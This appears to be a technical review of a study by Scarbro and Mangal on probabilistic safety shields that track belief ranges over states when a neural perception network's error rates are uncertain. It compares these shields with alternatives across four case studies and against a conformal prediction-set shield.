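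For every combination of a true state and a network output, they count how often the output occurs and calculate a confidence interval for its probability. If the network makes a certain mistake in 5 of 55 images, the 95% interval runs from 3% to 20%. If it never makes the mistake in 55 images, the true rate could still be as high as 6.5%. (These examples are calculated here.)

The guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct. The taxiing model has 16 states and 16 outputs, so it needs 256 intervals. For a 95% chance that all of them are correct, the method allows each interval a failure probability of only about 0.0002. With 55 images, this raises the upper limit on the rate of a mistake that never occurred from 6.5% to 15%. The experiments use a significance level of 0.05, but the paper doesn't make clear whether this applies to each interval or to all of them together. If it applies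 to each one, the argument gives no guarantee for the whole set.

The shield then tracks a belief, which assigns every state a probability based on all actions and outputs so far. Because the error rates are ranges, the belief is a range as well. In the paper's example, there are two possible states, and the shield puts the probability of state 1 between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then returns an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible new probability of state 1 is

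0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is about 0.87.

An action is safe in a given state if an ordinary shield that knew the state would allow it. The shield here allows an action if, under every belief in the range, the action is safe with probability at least θ (the source writes β). In the example, the shield allows an action that is safe only in state 1 when θ = 0.5 but blocks it when θ = 0.6.

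Calculating the exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes impractical because its shape gets more complicated with every step. Scarbro and Mangal instead calculate lower and upper limits for the probability of each state, so that the true belief always lies between them. These limits can be too wide, which makes the shield block more actions than it needs to.

This shield does come with a guarantee for whole runs. If the intervals are correct and the agent starts in the safe region, it stays there for N steps with a probability of at least

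(θγ)ᴺ,

whatever policy it follows among the allowed actions. Here γ is the lowest probability that an action of the ordinary shield keeps the agent in the safe region for one more step. In all four case studies γ is 1, so the ordinary shield would never fail if it knew the true state.

With θ = 0.95, the guarantee for 20 steps is 36%. In the taxiing case, 66% of the test runs at this setting had no failure. To raise the 20-step guarantee to 95%, θ would have to be about 0.997 (calculated here).

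The guarantee also assumes that the error rates during use lie within the measured ranges. These ranges account for the limited number of test images, but not for fog that was absent from those images. Glare is also a problem because it can make the network misread one image after another, even if its average error rate is low. Each state also covers a range of positions, and the network will misread the position of a plane that stays near the border between two states more often than the average for either state.

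### Four case studies

Scarbro and Mangal tested their shield in the following cases.

| Case | What the agent must do | Steps per run | States / outputs | Source of the error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Keep a plane near the center line | 20 | 16 / 16 | Measured on a taxiing network |
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a cart | 15 | 82 / 82 | Measured on a network trained for the study |
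| Obstacle | Cross a grid without hitting obstacles | 25 | 50 / 3 | Written by hand, with added noise |
| Refuel | Cross a grid without hitting obstacles or running out of fuel | 30 | 344 / 29 | Written by hand, with added noise |

They describe the TaxiNet data as real but don't say whether the images came from a camera or a simulator. In all four cases, the test runs draw the network's outputs at random according to the error rates, so none of them tests a shield on actual images.

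The next table compares the new shield, which uses belief ranges, with four others. The first uses only the latest output. The second tracks a single belief and treats the measured error rates as exact. The third approximates the range with up to 500 sampled beliefs. The fourth is the shield of Carr and colleagues. Each cell gives the percentage of 200 runs that failed, then the percentage that got stuck. For shields with a threshold θ, the table shows results for the value with the fewest failures.

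| Case | Latest output only | Single belief | Sampled beliefs | Belief ranges | Carr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 8.5 / 91.5 | 35.5 / 15.5 | 26.5 / 26.5 | 25.5 / 21.5 | 9 / 91 |
| Obstacle | 1 / 99 | 16 / 52.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 5.5 / 80.5 | 1 / 99 |
| CartPole | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 | too slow | 1.5 / 0 |
| Refuel | 0 / 97.5 | 0 / 84 | 0 / 100 | too slow | too many lists |

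In TaxiNet, the shield of Carr and colleagues blocked 91% of runs at the first step because the list of possible states always included states that required conflicting actions. The other 9% of runs count as failures, which is odd because a shield that allows no actions can't cause a failure. Some runs may have started in the failure state.

In CartPole, a single output almost identifies the state, so all the shields did equally well. Obstacle has only three outputs for 50 states, so the agent's history is essential. Using belief ranges instead of a single belief cut failures there to about a third, but it also cut the share of runs that reached the end from 31.5% to 14%.

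The advantage of belief ranges in TaxiNet is less certain than the table suggests. In further tests with different interval widths, Scarbro and Mangal chose the error rates within the intervals to cause as many failures as possible. The lowest failure rate was 27% with belief ranges and 29.5% with the single belief. The single-belief shield also completed 70% of its runs, compared with 53.5% for the belief-range shield.

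The results for Refuel were different when θ was chosen to maximize completed runs. The shield that considers only the latest output then completed 97% of its runs and failed in 3%, far better than the shields with memory. The paper includes no results for the agent without a shield, so we can't tell how much any of these shields contributed. In Refuel, the agent may have been safe most of the time even without a shield.

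Belief ranges are also slow to compute. In a TaxiNet model with only 16 states, one decision took 83 milliseconds, compared with 9 microseconds for a single belief. An Atari agent has 67 milliseconds per decision.

### Prediction sets against belief ranges

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shield with the conformal one, using the network and rendered images from the 2025 study. The table gives the results for runs of 20 steps.

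| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction sets, 95% coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Prediction sets, 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Single belief, θ = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| Belief ranges, θ = 0.9 | 32% | 46% | 22% |

None of these shields would be acceptable on a real taxiway. The conformal shield avoided most failures at the higher coverage level, but only by stopping the plane in most runs. It has no memory, so it can't use earlier images to rule out states, and it gives every state in its prediction set the same weight.

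The failure rate at 95% coverage is higher than coverage alone can explain. In this model, an action that is safe in the true state can't lead to a failure, so a run should fail only after a prediction set has missed the true state. If 5% of the sets missed it and the misses were independent, 64% of 20-step runs would contain a miss (calculated here). But 75% of the runs failed, so the sets probably missed the true state more than 5% of the time.

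There are several possible reasons. The shield combines one set for the plane's position with another for its heading. If each has 95% coverage, both may be correct for only 90% of images. The test runs also drew error rates from anywhere within the confidence intervals, so some runs had a worse network than the one Scarbro and colleagues calibrated. And places where the network does badly may have come up more often in the test runs than in the calibration images.
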